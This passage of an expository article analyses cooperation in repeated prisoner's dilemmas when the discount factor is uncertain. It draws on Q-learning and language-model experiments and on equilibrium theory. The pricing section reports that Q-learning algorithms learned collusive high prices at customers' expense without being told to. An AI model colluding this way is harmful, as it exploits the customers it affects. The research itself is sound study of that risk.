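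A designer usually knows R but is unsure of T and P, whereas this experiment varies R and keeps the other payoffs fixed. The results still apply because they depend on how large the gain from defecting (T−R) is relative to what cooperation adds (R−P). Those amounts are 18 and 7 at R = 32, 10 and 15 at R = 40, and 2 and 23 at R = 48, so the three values of R can represent strong, moderate and weak temptations to defect.

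Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of agents for each combination. Each pair trained until neither agent had changed its preferred action in any situation for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The researchers then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. For the human comparison, they used data from earlier experiments and recruited 240 people to play the four combinations with high δ and R for which there was too little data. For people, δ was the chance that another round would follow. Fréchette and Yuksel found that people treat that chance differently from ordinary discounting, so this difference in set-up may explain some of the gap between people and algorithms.

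### When cooperation pays and the agents still defect

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the discount factor is almost twice δ*. An agent facing grim trigger would get 160 from cooperating and 50 + 0.75 × 100 = 125 from defecting. But the Q-learning agents cooperated in only 0.35% of rounds, and almost 99% of them learned to always defect. People cooperated in about 60% of rounds. Longer memory raised the agents' cooperation only slightly, to 2% of rounds when they remembered two rounds and 0.5% when they remembered three.

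δ* tells us whether cooperation would last between two agents that already play grim trigger. Two learners have to get there first, and early training probably pushes them away from it. At the start both act almost at random. Against a random partner at R = 40, cooperating earns (40+12)/2 = 26 a round on average and defecting earns (50+25)/2 = 37.5. A random partner does not retaliate either, so defection has no later cost. Both agents learn to defect, and after that an agent that tries cooperation alone gets 12 where it would have had 25. They can leave mutual defection only if both happen to change at about the same time.

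People have a lifetime of practice before they take part in a laboratory experiment. Kasberger and colleagues point out that humans can infer each other's intentions and need only a few rounds or games to start cooperating, whereas the algorithms begin with no prior experience.

### Risk dominance and the basin of attraction

Economists use a stricter condition than δ*, called risk dominance, which accounts for doubt about the partner. Grim trigger is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect.

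With even odds, the gain from cooperating with a grim trigger partner has to be at least as large as the loss of P−S to one that always defects:

R/(1−δ) − T − δP/(1−δ) ≥ P − S

Solving for δ gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (T+P−R−S)/(T−S)

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is risk dominant only if the discount factor δ is high enough. The threshold is 0.82 when the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, is 32, 0.61 when R is 40, and 0.39 when R is 48. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, cooperation is risk dominant and can also be sustained in equilibrium, but the algorithms still defect, so neither condition is sufficient for cooperation.

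Both conditions are either met or not, while the basin of attraction of always defecting is a matter of degree. It is the highest probability of a grim trigger partner at which an agent still does best by always defecting. It equals the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is also the belief an agent needed in Maor and Solan's model before it would cooperate. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the loss is 25−12 = 13 and the gain is 160−125 = 35, so the basin is 13/48, or 0.27. The table sorts all twelve combinations by this number.

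| R | δ | Basin of always defecting | Algorithms cooperate | People cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% | 8% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0% | 21% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 3% | 45% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.35% | 60% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 9% | 36% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 31% | 68% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 38% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 39% | 80% |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 66% | 89% |
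| 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 55% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 60% | 88% |

Basin size ranks the algorithms' results in nearly the right order. Risk dominance corresponds to a basin of one half, but the algorithms cooperate little unless the basin is below about 0.2. For an uncertain designer, the basin is more useful than δ* because it shows how far above the threshold δ has to be. However, the 0.2 cut-off is specific to these algorithms and settings, and people cooperated in 45% of rounds at a basin of 0.38.

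Even in the best conditions, the algorithms cooperated in only about 60% of rounds. The maximum is 60% in the paper's text but 66% in its results table, for R = 48 and δ = 0.9. At R = 48, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered their cooperation from 66% to 60%, although the theory gives no reason for a more patient agent to cooperate less.

### What the algorithms learn to play

The fall at R = 48 comes from a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which they had not seen documented before. An agent that plays it cooperates only if both agents defected in the previous round. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. At R = 48 this was the most common strategy, and its share rose from 56% at δ = 0.9 to 64% at δ = 0.95.

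Win-shift-lose-shift is a poor strategy. Two agents that play it average (48+25)/2 = 36.5 a round when they could both get 48. It also isn't an equilibrium. An agent could defect in the rounds where its partner cooperates and get 50 instead of 48, with no later penalty, because the partner was going to defect in the next round anyway. The agents don't learn to do this because each updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. Its estimate of what follows a lone defection can therefore date from a time when both agents always defected. That old estimate is too low, so defecting appears worse than cooperating despite the extra 2.

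More exploration keeps these estimates up to date. Kasberger and colleagues measure exploration as the average number of times an agent would try each entry in its table purely by chance. When they raised this number from 20 to 1,000, win-shift-lose-shift became rarer and the algorithms turned to win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. Two agents that play it keep cooperating, and if one defects, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

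Because the punishment lasts only one round, this strategy requires more patience than grim trigger. Defecting gains T−R now and costs R−P in the next round, so the strategy can be an equilibrium only if

δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P)

The minimum discount factor for win-stay-lose-shift to be an equilibrium is 0.09 at R = 48 and 0.67 at R = 40. At R = 32 it is 18/7, above the maximum possible discount factor of 1. Kasberger and colleagues describe the strategy as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, but with their payoffs a defection gains 18 and loses less than 7. The thresholds fit the effect of extra exploration at δ = 0.95, which raised cooperation from 55% to 85% at R = 40 and from 60% to 91% at R = 48, but lowered it from 38% to 8% at R = 32. A designer should therefore compute the threshold for the strategy that agents actually learn, which for these algorithms was almost never grim trigger.

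Even the win-stay-lose-shift threshold underestimates how high δ must be for trained algorithms to mostly cooperate. At R = 40, that threshold is 0.67 and δ* is 0.40, but with heavy exploration the algorithms only switched to mostly cooperating above 0.9. They never cooperated at δ = 0.75, and cooperated in about 20% of rounds at δ = 0.9 and 85% at δ = 0.95. A designer who estimates δ at 0.9 ± 0.05 therefore can't tell whether the agents will rarely or usually cooperate.

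An agent's training partners also matter. In another experiment, Kasberger and colleagues put the algorithms in groups of ten and gave each a new partner whenever a game ended, as in the human experiments. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, but cooperation still stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. A trading agent that learns with many partners may therefore need even more favourable conditions to cooperate than one that learns with a single partner.

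### Pricing, where cooperation is collusion

Much of economists' interest in Q-learning comes from pricing. If two sellers let algorithms set their prices, "cooperating" means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. Kasberger and colleagues build on simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021), in which Q-learning algorithms often learned to charge collusive prices without being told to. When one algorithm undercut the other, average prices fell and then gradually recovered, much as they would if the algorithms were punishing the deviation.

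Unlike the designer of the trading agents, a designer who wants competition may prefer a δ below the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, δ did not have to be that low. At R = 48, where δ* is 0.08, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 cut cooperation from 66% to 3%. The effect may be less regular in a real pricing problem, which has many possible prices. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion rose with δ only when δ was already fairly high.

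A low δ does not guarantee competition either. Kasberger and colleagues cite several studies in which Q-learning algorithms without memory ended up cooperating, although theory predicts that they will defect at every δ because they can't punish defection. It may be better to change how the algorithm learns. In work by Asker and colleagues (2024), algorithms that updated their estimates only for the price they had charged kept prices above the competitive level. When the algorithms also updated their estimates for the prices they had not charged, prices soon fell to the one-round equilibrium. Changing the learning rule also avoids making the agent short-sighted about its stock and regular customers, as a low δ would.

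### Language models and the chance of another round

A Q-learning agent has the discount factor δ in its update rule, whereas a language model is told about the game's future in a sentence of its prompt and has usually had no training on the game. Several experiments have varied that sentence and recorded how the models play. These results are more direct evidence of how the models weigh future payoffs than a questionnaire about their patience.

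In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and ten classic strategies such as grim trigger. They used the trading agents' payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and instructed the models to maximise their total score. They also told the models the payoffs and the probability that the match would end after each round. This probability was 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. δ* is again 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.6, so by either threshold, cooperation should be possible in the two longer games but not in the shortest.

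Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less as the discount factor fell, in 85% of its moves at δ = 0.9, 77% at δ = 0.75 and 2% at δ = 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated most at the lowest discount factor, with rates of 88%, 87% and 96% at the same three values. After each phase of a tournament, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. At δ = 0.25, GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third phase, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

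Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapts to the length of the game and that the OpenAI model is rigid. The evidence that Gemini adapts is good, because it defected even though several of its opponents opened by cooperating. The rise in GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate could occur without any change in strategy. At δ = 0.25 a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so three quarters of all moves are opening moves, and an agent that always opens by cooperating and retaliates later would cooperate more often than in longer matches. The rate is also based on only about 120 moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once. It does show that the model did not start defecting when further rounds became unlikely.

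In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) took an earlier experiment on people and repeated it on six language models. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, so δ* is 35/65, or 0.54, and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.67. The prompt gave the probability that the game would continue as 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In a separate condition, it gave the length of the game as exactly one round, which is the same game as a continuation probability of 0. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

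| | Exactly one round | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses both thresholds. People cooperated 10 percentage points more, while no model's rate rose by even one point and GPT-4o's fell by 12. The differences between the models are far larger than any effect of δ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated when it knew that there would be no next round, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated when cooperation was an equilibrium. (Defecting is also an equilibrium, so the latter two did nothing irrational.)

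Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 38% to 100% between two descriptions of a single round, which is harder to explain by incentives. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning continuation may prompt cooperation regardless of the stated probability. The samples are small, with 32 choices per model at δ = 0, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 that their makers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better at the arithmetic. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 already reasoned at length before answering, and they did not respond to δ either.

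### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Rescaling the payoffs provides another test. If a designer multiplies T, R, P and S by 10, the numerator and denominator of δ* both grow tenfold, so δ* stays the same. The strategic situation is unchanged, so an agent whose only objective is its payoffs should behave as before.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large respond to the size of the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were penalties that the agents were meant to minimize: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and, if only one agent defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the cooperator. They multiplied these by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no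 consistent pattern. In Vietnamese with the smallest penalties, Claude seemed to misread the task and try to collect penalties.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran a much larger version with newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B. The study covered 10,000 games, with ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000 and five languages. Cooperation again changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average over the models describes none of them. Several of these models date from 2026, so the problem was probably not confined to the older ones. However, most of the five are the small, cheap versions in their families.

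Each agent in this experiment also had a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. At the smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so "cooperative" might mean helping the police, which here would be defecting. That can't fully explain the result, because the persona's effect reversed at larger scales for Claude and Gemini.

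In both experiments the models knew that the game would last ten rounds. Backward induction therefore predicts defection throughout, and the results do not test whether δ* is the right threshold. They do show that multiplying every payoff by the same factor, which leaves ratios such as δ* unchanged, can change how these models behave. So quoting profits in cents instead of euros could change how honestly the trading agents deal. This sensitivity also makes it harder to set a charge for defecting, which has to scale with the payoffs anyway.

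### The same instructions in a different format

The wording around the payoffs can matter as much as the payoffs. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds with the trading agents' payoffs. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. Only the layout varied, between a paragraph of prose, a list of bullet points and a table. Over 30 runs per layout, this changed the cooperation rate of OpenAI's gpt-5.2 by up to 76 percentage points, and that of another of the four models tested by 1 point.

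The strongest response to δ in any of these experiments was Gemini's fall of 83 points in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. A change of layout alone can thus have almost as large an effect as cutting δ from 0.9 to 0.25. Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should measure this sensitivity separately for each model and each claim, since it varies so much between models. To find out whether a language-model agent responds to δ, a designer would have to test each value of δ under several wordings and repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

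## Strategies that hold across ranges of discount factors and payoffs

A designer who can't measure δ, T and P exactly can look for a strategy that works whatever their exact values are. Grim trigger does this to some extent. For the trading agents (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), it is an equilibrium at δ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.99, and the agents play it the same way at each value. Training alone rarely produced grim trigger in the Q-learning experiments, so a designer who wants a particular strategy would have to program it or train the agents specifically to follow it. Neither approach changes the agents' rewards.

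### One strategy for every high discount factor

Cavounidis and colleagues call a pair of strategies a Blackwell equilibrium if there is some threshold below 1 such that the pair is an equilibrium whenever both agents' discount factors are at or above it. The two discount factors can differ. Each strategy must also be a best reply after every possible history, so neither agent can rely on a threat it would not want to carry out. The name refers to David Blackwell, who in 1962 studied strategies that are optimal for a single decision-maker at all high discount factors.

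Under perfect monitoring, where each agent sees everything the other has done, grim trigger is a Blackwell equilibrium because it remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above δ*. The agents do not need to know their exact discount factors, as long as it is common knowledge that both are above δ*.

The designer still needs limits on the payoffs, because δ* depends on them. It rises with T and with P, so only the highest plausible values matter. Suppose R is 3, T lies somewhere between 4.5 and 5.5, and P between 0.5 and 2. The highest possible threshold is then (5.5−3)/(5.5−2), or 0.71. If the designer is confident that both agents have a δ of at least 0.75, grim trigger is an equilibrium at every combination of payoffs in those ranges, and estimating T and P more precisely would not change the choice of strategy. (This covers only the designer's ignorance. The agents still have to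 know the payoffs.)

### Why randomising needs an exact δ

Grim trigger never requires an agent to randomise. Many of the more sophisticated strategies in game theory do, and those are the ones that fail when the discount factor δ is uncertain.

An agent will randomise between two actions only if it is indifferent between them, since otherwise it would take the better one. Suppose a trading agent's partner is cooperating this week. If the agent cheats, two weeks of mutual defection follow and then cooperation resumes. Cheating gains T−R = 2 now and loses R−P = 2 in each of the next two weeks, so the net gain is

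2 − 2δ − 2δ²

An agent is indifferent between honesty and cheating only at δ ≈ 0.618. At δ = 0.6 cheating is better by 0.08, and at δ = 0.65 honesty is better by about 0.15. A designer could adjust the punishment to make an agent with a different δ indifferent, but each adjustment works for only one value of δ.

Cavounidis and colleagues prove that no punishment, however elaborate, gets round this. The advantage of one action over another always has the form

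d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …

where d₀ is the difference in this round's payoff, d₁ the difference in the next round's, and so on. In a Blackwell equilibrium, an agent that randomises must be indifferent throughout a range of δ, so the sum must be zero throughout that range. A sum of this kind can be zero on a whole interval only if every coefficient is zero. In particular d₀ must be zero, which means that the two actions must pay the same in the current round, before any consequences arrive. Cavounidis and colleagues call this myopic indifference. In the prisoner's dilemma defecting always pays more in the current round, so there an agent in a Blackwell equilibrium never randomises.

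Under perfect monitoring this costs little, because agents need randomising only for certain punishments. Cavounidis and colleagues illustrate the cost with a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column (player 1's payoff comes first):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 can punish player 1 most harshly by playing Left and Right equally often, which holds player 1 to 0.5. But Right always gives player 2 more than Left in the current round, so player 2 would randomise between them only at one exact δ. Left and Middle both give player 2 zero, so it can randomise between those at any δ. Playing Left three quarters of the time and Middle one quarter holds player 1 to 0.75. This is milder than the harshest punishment but harsher than the best fixed action, which holds player 1 to 1. The folk theorem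 still holds with these milder punishments. Subject to a technical condition, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above those the punishments hold them to. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't need a milder punishment, because the harshest one is mutual defection, which involves no randomising.

### A noisy signal that both agents see

Firms often can't see what their partner did and have to judge it from shared but unreliable evidence, such as the market price. Cavounidis and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, so δ* would be 1/3 if actions were visible. Instead, both agents see a good or bad signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperated, 0.8 if exactly one did, and 0.1 if neither did.

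This signal can't show which agent cheated, so a punishment has to hurt both. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner gains 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.2. To deter cheating, a bad signal has to reduce each agent's later payoffs by 1/(0.2−0.1) = 10. Honest agents still get a bad signal in one round out of ten, so they lose 10 × 0.1 = 1 a round to undeserved punishment. That leaves each with 1 a round, compared with 2 under full cooperation, and more patience does not raise the figure. (Cavounidis and colleagues' text gives the fully cooperative payoff as 1 each, but their matrix gives 2.)

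This limited cooperation does not depend on the exact δ. Under one simple rule, both agents cooperate until a bad signal arrives, defect for a fixed number of rounds, and then start again. If this punishment lasts fewer than 11 rounds, the rule is not an equilibrium at any δ.

| Rounds of punishment | Lowest δ at which the rule works | Average payoff at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.984 | 0.98 |
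| 15 | 0.947 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.928 | 0.71 |
| For ever | 0.909 | 0.18 |

Longer punishments sustain cooperation at more values of the discount factor δ but lose more payoff after false alarms. A designer who is sure that δ exceeds 0.985 can choose an 11-round punishment. One who thinks δ could be as low as 0.93 needs about 20 rounds, which loses over a quarter of the payoff if δ turns out to be 0.99. Grim trigger works over the widest range but is nearly worthless to patient agents, because a bad signal eventually ends cooperation permanently.

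If the agents knew δ exactly, they could do slightly better by occasionally defecting on purpose, because cheating raises the chance of a bad signal much more when the partner is also defecting. If each agent defects in 5% of rounds, cheating raises that chance from 0.105 to 0.235. The punishment needed then falls from 10 to about 7.7, and each agent ends up with a payoff of about 1.04. That is the best the two can do on equal terms, so in this game not knowing δ lowers their payoffs by only 4%, far less than the noise does.

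Cavounidis and colleagues' general result assumes that the agents have no shared randomising device, such as a random number that both can see. In almost every game (the exceptions need an exact coincidence of payoffs and probabilities), agents in a Blackwell equilibrium then randomise only if they are playing an equilibrium of the stage game. Otherwise, an agent cannot randomise even between two actions that give the same payoff now, because the choice changes the odds of the signals, and later play has to depend on the signals, so the later payoffs differ. Agents can still sustain a wide range of payoffs without randomising if the signals distinguish one agent's cheating from the other's. For the trading firms, an inspection report that identified the sender of bad goods could therefore be much more useful than a better estimate of δ.

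A shared randomising device also lets the agents restart the game. After each round, with probability p, both forget the past and begin again. A deviation then affects play only until the next restart, so an agent with discount factor δ has the same incentive to deviate as an agent with discount factor δ(1−p) has without restarts. Suppose a strategy is an equilibrium only for δ between 0.85 and 0.95. With p = 0.1, it becomes an equilibrium for every δ from about 0.944 upwards, because 0.9 times any such δ falls between 0.85 and 0.9. Restarts can therefore protect a strategy against agents that turn out more patient than expected, but not against less patient ones.

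### Separate signals

The result is much worse when each agent has only private evidence. Cavounidis and colleagues assume that signals are conditionally independent, meaning that given the actions, one agent's signal carries no information about the other's. They also assume that every signal can occur after any actions. Permanent defection is then the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, however patient the agents are and however accurate the signals.

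Suppose two trading agents both plan to ship good products in the first week and to retaliate if the products they receive seem bad. Agent A's inspection indicates that B's products are bad. A knows that B planned to ship good ones, so it concludes that the inspection was wrong. B doesn't know A's result, and B's own inspection is independent of it, so A expects B to behave the same next week as it would have after a good result. A therefore has no reason to retaliate only after a bad result, unless it is indifferent between retaliating and not. The prisoner's dilemma allows this indifference only at isolated values of the discount factor δ. If A won't retaliate, B has no reason to ship good products.

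Cooperation fails here because δ is unknown; private signals alone need not prevent it. Matsushima proved in 2004 that patient players who know δ can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with signals of this kind. They do so by randomising in a way that an unknown δ rules out.

Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge that conditional independence is a special case and leave general private monitoring as an open question. Two inspections of related shipments would probably be correlated, and the argument above does not cover that case. The result also depends on the game. In hawk-dove, each player would rather be aggressive towards a peaceful partner, but mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both. The paper uses payoffs of 4 each for mutual peace, 0 each for mutual aggression, and 5 for an aggressor against 1 for its victim, with private signals that are right 90% of the time.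 If a partner is aggressive exactly half the time, a player is indifferent between peace and aggression in the current round, at any δ. In the paper's strategy, players are peaceful in odd rounds and react to their signals in even rounds. A player that has been peaceful then meets aggression half the time, while one that has been aggressive meets it 17 times out of 18. By the paper's inequality, this is an equilibrium for every δ of at least 0.75 (the paper prints 18/23, or about 0.78, because of an arithmetic error).

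The trading firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, so their designers can't use this exception. The designers could have both agents read the same inspection reports, which would make the monitoring public instead of private.

### Slight doubts about the partner's payoffs

All the results so far assume that the agents know the payoffs. Chassang and Takahashi (2009), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games*, keep δ fixed but make the agents slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs, and find that grim trigger is not the most robust way to sustain cooperation.

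In one example, each round has a random state, numbered from 1 to L. States 1 to L−1 have the payoffs of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In state L, agent 1 has an overwhelming reason to defect, perhaps because its firm needs cash that week. Agent 1 sees the state, but agent 2 sees a number that is equally likely to be correct or one too low. If L is 1,000, agent 1 has this reason to defect in one round out of a thousand.

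Suppose the trading agents with δ = 0.55, just above δ* = 0.5, play grim trigger. If agent 2 sees the number L−1, the state is equally likely to be L−1 or L, so there is an even chance that agent 1 will defect. Cooperating gains 0.44 if agent 1 cooperates and loses 1 if agent 1 defects, so agent 2 defects. In state L−1, agent 1 has no temptation of its own to defect, but agent 2 is equally likely to see L−1 or L−2 and defects if it sees L−1. Agent 1 therefore faces the same even odds and also defects. The same reasoning applies in every state down to state 1. Maor and Solan's players, who knew each other's δ almost exactly, lost cooperation by a similar process of elimination.

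Grim trigger is robust to this kind of doubt only if cooperating is worthwhile at even odds that the other agent will cooperate, which is the risk-dominance condition. For the trading agents, this requires a δ above 0.6. Unlike δ*, this threshold depends on S, so the two can move in opposite directions when the payoffs change. If the firms become more dependent on each other, so that T falls from 5 to 4.8 and S from 0 to −0.6, δ* falls from 0.5 to 0.47, which suggests that cooperation has become easier, but the threshold for robust cooperation under grim trigger rises from 0.6 to 0.63.

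Grim trigger is fragile because it punishes the victim of a defection along with the offender. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets S in that round and P forever after. Chassang and Takahashi propose selective punishment instead. If one agent deviates, it must cooperate while its partner defects. After each such round, the punishment continues with probability ρ, and otherwise both return to cooperation. If the offender defects during the punishment, the punishment continues. If both agents deviate in the same round, both defect forever.

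The table shows a trading agent's total payoff from this round onwards under each of the two strategies, with δ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.5.

| Strategy | Agent's choice now | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | 6.67 | 1.22 |
| Grim trigger | Defect | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| Selective punishment | Cooperate | 6.67 | 5.18 |
| Selective punishment | Defect | 6.39 | 2.22 |

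Under selective punishment, an agent does better by cooperating even if its partner defects, because it can expect compensation. Doubts about the partner therefore give it no reason to defect first. A suitable ρ exists whenever δ exceeds both δ* and (P−S)/(R−S). For the trading agents, the second threshold is 1/3, so selective punishment protects cooperation whenever δ exceeds δ* = 0.5. If S were −2, selective punishment would require δ above 0.6, and grim trigger would require δ above 0.71. Chassang and Takahashi also show that if the agents are too impatient for one of them to accept being cheated in return for later rewards, only permanent defection is robust.

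Selective punishment is also hard to use when δ is unknown, because the right ρ depends on δ. With ρ = 0.5, the strategy is an equilibrium only for δ between 0.5 and 2/3. A more patient agent caught in mutual defection would rather cooperate alone, accept the punishment and return to mutual cooperation, so the threat of permanent defection after a joint deviation is no longer credible. At δ = 0.9, ρ would have to be between about 0.935 and 0.944. Restarts solve this problem because if the agents restart with probability 1/3 after each round, ρ = 0.5 works for every δ above 0.75. The agents need a shared random number to coordinate restarts, but the strategy already uses one to decide when a punishment ends. Selective punishment with restarts tolerates uncertainty about δ and slight uncertainty about payoffs at the same time, provided each agent can see what the other did.

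Chassang and Takahashi's result applies only when the agents are nearly certain of the payoffs in any given round. It does not help a designer who has assumed T = 5 for a trade in which T is always 7.

### Leaving part of the strategy open

*The Robustness of Incomplete Penal Codes in Repeated Interactions* (Gossner, 2020) shows that complete penal codes, which spell out the whole strategy, have limited robustness to small changes in payoffs. An instruction for some remote history may be optimal at the assumed payoffs but slightly suboptimal at the true ones. Gossner therefore studies incomplete penal codes, which specify the players' behaviour after only some histories, and proves a folk theorem for codes that are robust in this sense. Cavounidis and colleagues note that Gossner's perturbations include changes in the discount factor as well as the payoffs, and that how players fill the gaps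 may depend on the details of the game.

For the trading agents, an incomplete code might require good shipments as long as nobody has cheated, and a period of lower payoffs for any agent that cheats, without specifying every shipment in that period. The designer could write this code without knowing the exact payoffs. But the agents would have to fill any gaps the designer leaves, in a way that is optimal at the true payoffs and δ. The agents tested so far give little reason to trust them with this. The Q-learners settled on a strategy that was not an equilibrium, and several language models cooperated at the same rate regardless of the chance of another round.

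### Learning payoffs that nobody knows at the start

Agents can also learn unknown payoffs as they play. *Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (Yamamoto, 2012) models two players who don't know the state of the world, which is fixed at the start and may affect the payoffs, the signals they receive or both. For instance, two firms entering a new market may not know how sales respond to a rival's secret price cut. Each player learns about the state from private signals and can't see what the other has learned, so one may be almost sure that demand is high without knowing whether the other has reached the same view.

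Yamamoto avoids the problem of beliefs about beliefs by looking for strategies that remain a Nash equilibrium in every possible state and after every history. A player's best choice then does not depend on its beliefs about the state or about what its partner has seen. The strategies work for any initial beliefs, and even for players who update their beliefs badly, which is useful for trained agents.

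A strategy that is optimal in every state can still make use of what the players learn, because the players act on signals that depend on the state. The same rule therefore produces different behaviour when demand is high than when it is low. Yamamoto proves that if the signals are informative enough for each player to work out the state in the long run, patient players can eventually get payoffs as if both had known the state from the beginning. In one of the paper's examples, two players contribute to a shared project without knowing how much a contribution is worth, and a simple pattern of punishing and forgiving achieves an efficient result.

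The players still need a complete list of possible states at the start, and the strategy must be optimal in each. Signals must also reveal the state, which is a hard requirement for the trading agents to meet because honest trade yields no direct data on T. In some games, no strategies of this kind exist.

Uncertainty about δ is an obstacle here too. Strategies of the type Yamamoto builds on mostly involve randomising, with probabilities chosen to keep the partner indifferent. Cavounidis and colleagues' result implies that, in a prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals, any cooperation these strategies achieve depends on an exact δ. A designer in that setting can therefore use them to achieve cooperation without knowing the payoffs only if the discount factor is known.

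### Judging a partner by results

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, propose a rule that needs neither the partner's actions nor beliefs about them. The agent looks only at its own average reward so far. It cooperates while the average is above a cutoff and defects otherwise. The cutoff lies between what the agent would earn if both cooperated and what it would earn by cooperating with a defector:

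cutoff = (1−α) × (reward from mutual cooperation) + α × (reward from being exploited)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. For the trading agents with α = 0.05 the cutoff is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85. T, P and δ do not appear in it.

In games more complex than the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour that the agent has to learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer train two versions of an agent by having each play against copies of itself. One version receives only its own reward and learns to be selfish, while the other also receives its partner's reward and learns to cooperate. They then simulate many games between two cooperators, and many between a cooperator and a defector, to estimate the total reward to expect by each point in the game. The finished agent compares its actual total with these estimates to decide which of the two learned behaviours to use.

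Peysakhovich and Lerer tested their conditional agents in a fishing game where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 and grow to be worth 3 as they swim to the other side. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for one's partner. From 50 trained pairs, they set up 22 matches between conditional agents and agents that always cooperated or always defected. The conditional agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully.

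The theoretical guarantee applies to undiscounted long-run averages. If a partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below the cutoff, the partner earns no more in the long run than it would from mutual defection. A partner can still profit by keeping the agent's average just above the cutoff. With α = 0.05, it can cheat in slightly less than 5% of weeks indefinitely and earn about 3.1 a week, compared with 3 if it never cheats.

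Impatient partners can exploit the averaging. After 190 good weeks, a partner can cheat ten weeks in a row before the agent's average falls to the cutoff of 2.85. At δ = 0.9, the partner gains 13.0 from those ten weeks and loses at most 7.0 afterwards, even if the agent never cooperates again. Grim trigger would have deterred this partner easily, since δ* is 0.5. Although the cutoff can be set without knowing δ, whether it deters a partner still depends on δ, and the longer the relationship has gone well, the more patient the partner must be for it to work. Averaging over only recent weeks would speed up the response but cause more false alarms.

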